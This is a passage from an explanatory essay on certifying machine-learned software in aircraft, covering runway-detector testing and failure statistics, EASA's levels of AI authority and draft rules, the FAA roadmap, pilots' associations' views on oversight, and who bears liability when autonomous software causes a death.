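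Tests of a runway detector should also look for the mistakes that people make. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew at San Francisco mistook a taxiway for the runway and nearly landed on four airliners waiting there. A detector trained only on pictures with one obvious strip of tarmac might make the same mistake, so the data should include pictures of parallel taxiways, closed runways and straight roads.

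The next tests measure generalisation, meaning performance on new cases. By the 3/*n* rule applied earlier to Waymo's mileage, ten thousand independent approaches without a miss show a failure rate below about one in 3,300. If the aircraft makes one approach per flight hour, showing that it meets the limit for a "major" failure takes 300,000 approaches without a miss, and the limit for a "hazardous" one takes 30 million. Filming at 30 frames a second doesn't help much, because frames from the same approach are nearly identical.

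This arithmetic largely explains EASA's caution. In 2024 it said it would at first refuse trained components at levels A and B, the levels for components whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The runway detector could therefore help a pilot who can see the runway, or check another landing system, but it could not be the only system keeping an aircraft on course.

The company also has to test the detector in glare, in rain and with a dirty lens. It has to repeat its tests on the computer the aircraft will carry, because a network can behave differently on different hardware, as Lockheed's engineers found with their dogfighting program. A simple monitor of the kind that flew on the X-62A could compare the detector's output with a position from satellite navigation and reject the output if the two don't match.

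Once the aircraft is in service, the company has to watch for declines in the detector's performance, which could happen if an airport repaints its markings. The detector is not allowed to learn from such changes by itself. EASA told Halldale that learning must happen on the ground and reach the aircraft through controlled updates. The detector misses some possible improvement this way, but if it learned by itself, every aircraft would gradually come to differ from the one the regulator approved.

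### How EASA grades AI

EASA sorts systems by how much authority they take from people. The crop-spraying examples in this table are illustrations.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example in a crop-spraying aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The pilot, with better information | Power lines highlighted on a screen |
| 1B | The pilot, with help in choosing | A suggested route around the lines |
| 2A | The system, as the pilot directs | Flying a route that the pilot has chosen |
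| 2B | The system and pilot together, with the pilot able to override | Changing the route while the pilot supervises |
| 3A | The system, with a person safeguarding it from a distance | Spraying alone, with a remote pilot on call |
| 3B | The system alone | Spraying with nobody supervising |

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) adds a level 0 for software that processes information in the background. These levels are separate from the assurance level, and regulators need both because a level 1 system that highlights the wrong runway could contribute to a fatal crash, while a level 3 drone over an empty field might harm nobody.

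EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, partly to carry out the EU's AI Act. They cover only levels 1 and 2. They also exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*. The public comment period closed in March 2026, but EASA had not published its responses by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

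A crop-duster flown by machine-learned software would be at level 3, outside the proposed rules. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, which for the first time covers level 3 and reinforcement learning, the method behind the dogfighting software. EASA (2026) describes operations in which the person is "either remotely present, or not present".

The draft is not law, and some of its ideas are contentious. According to mefby's blog post about it, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an independent system could take over part of the monitoring from a person, and a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where a failure would be catastrophic. The second idea would suit crop-spraying, where removing the pilot has an obvious benefit. But the company would have to estimate that benefit before the aircraft had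 flown much, and Boeing's estimates of how pilots would respond to MCAS show the risk of relying on such forecasts.

In *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, Weitering (2024) reports that EASA expected systems that work with pilots this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050. The earlier date is uncertain, because the head of training at a flying school told Halldale that EASA expects no level 2 approvals before 2035. The first applications are likely to be modest. Dubois names runway-overrun warnings, followed by detection of other traffic.

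### The American approach

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in July 2024. It sets no dates and, unlike EASA's, does not define levels of AI authority. It mainly distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps adapting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's concern that a learning system could change in ways that weaken its "original safety profile".

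Companies have to work out much of the detail with the FAA. According to Unmanned Airspace, the agency wanted applicants to disclose their use of AI early and planned to take part directly in such projects because they are unusual. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have proposed general certification rules for learned systems. Working case by case lets the FAA learn from real projects before it writes rules. It also means small companies can't easily know in advance what evidence will be enough, and outsiders see less of what the agency has accepted.

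### The pilots' associations and the industry

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, the European and international pilots' associations, set out a joint position in December 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They would let AI offer a pilot options, with its reasons and its confidence in each, but never a single fixed outcome. The pilot would choose, start any action and be able to override the result. The associations consider "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can trace, unsuitable for aircraft. They also want pilots to share in the value of the flight data that companies use to train AI.

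They argue that assigning blame honestly requires that a pilot who stays responsible for the outcome has enough control and understanding to deserve that responsibility. Vasquez's case in Tempe shows what can happen otherwise. They also fear that people who share decisions with software would act to avoid liability instead of choosing the best outcome.

Part of the industry accepts this. Ryan reports that Kairós, which makes software to help crews compare options, said "the pilot remains the decision-maker" when describing it. The training company CAE told Halldale that it is content with a framework that adjusts human oversight to the risk. Makers of uncrewed aircraft cannot agree to the associations' terms so easily, because a pilot cannot override anything while the radio link is down. They reply that an aircraft with nobody aboard keeps the pilot out of danger, and that a person who must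 approve every action can be too slow.

There is good evidence for the second point, since Auto GCAS has saved unconscious pilots who could not have chosen from a list of options. It uses conventional software, but a rule against learned systems acting first would also forbid a learned version that worked better. The associations say that AI should have no more authority than a normal aircraft system, yet flight envelope protection is a normal system and already blocks some of a pilot's commands. Their position is strongest for airliners, which have two pilots and where the second has repeatedly proved useful. It is much weaker for a small aircraft over a field, where requiring a pilot aboard would keep that pilot in danger.

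### Who answers for a decision that no person made

An uncrewed cargo aircraft could lose its link to the remote pilot and then its engine. The pilot's screen would be blank, so learned software alone would choose a field to land in. If the camera failed to detect a farm worker there, the aircraft could kill the worker.

For levels 1 and 2, EASA expects responsibility to stay where it is today, because a person still oversees the system. For level 3, it lists "who remains responsible" as a question that regulators should ask. The FAA's roadmap puts responsibility for meeting safety requirements on the system's designer and developer, not on the AI. This is correct but incomplete, because the operator may have chosen a route over farms at harvest time, and the regulator may have approved it.

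Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong, in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), argues that responsibility should follow this whole chain of choices. Yi separates the ability to make a decision from the authority to make it. Regulators, Yi says, should specify which decisions software may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which it may take in an emergency for people to review later. Naming a supervisor is not enough if that person lacks the time, information or means to change the outcome. In the example, it would be unfair to blame the remote pilot for the field, but reasonable to ask who decided that one pilot could supervise ten aircraft.

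Compensating victims is easier than deciding who is to blame. In Britain, an aircraft's owner usually has to pay people it injures on the ground even if nobody was negligent. New EU liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, so a victim can claim against its maker for a defect without proving carelessness. The worker's family could therefore receive compensation before anyone knew why the software selected that field.

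Finding out why still matters, because every other aircraft with the same software might make the same choice. With hand-written rules, investigators can usually find the line that led to the decision. With a learned system, they need the pictures it received, the exact version that was running and the alternatives it rejected. The aircraft can record these only if its designers planned for it. Investigators can then rerun the software on the same pictures, changing one thing at a time to see whether it still picks the field.
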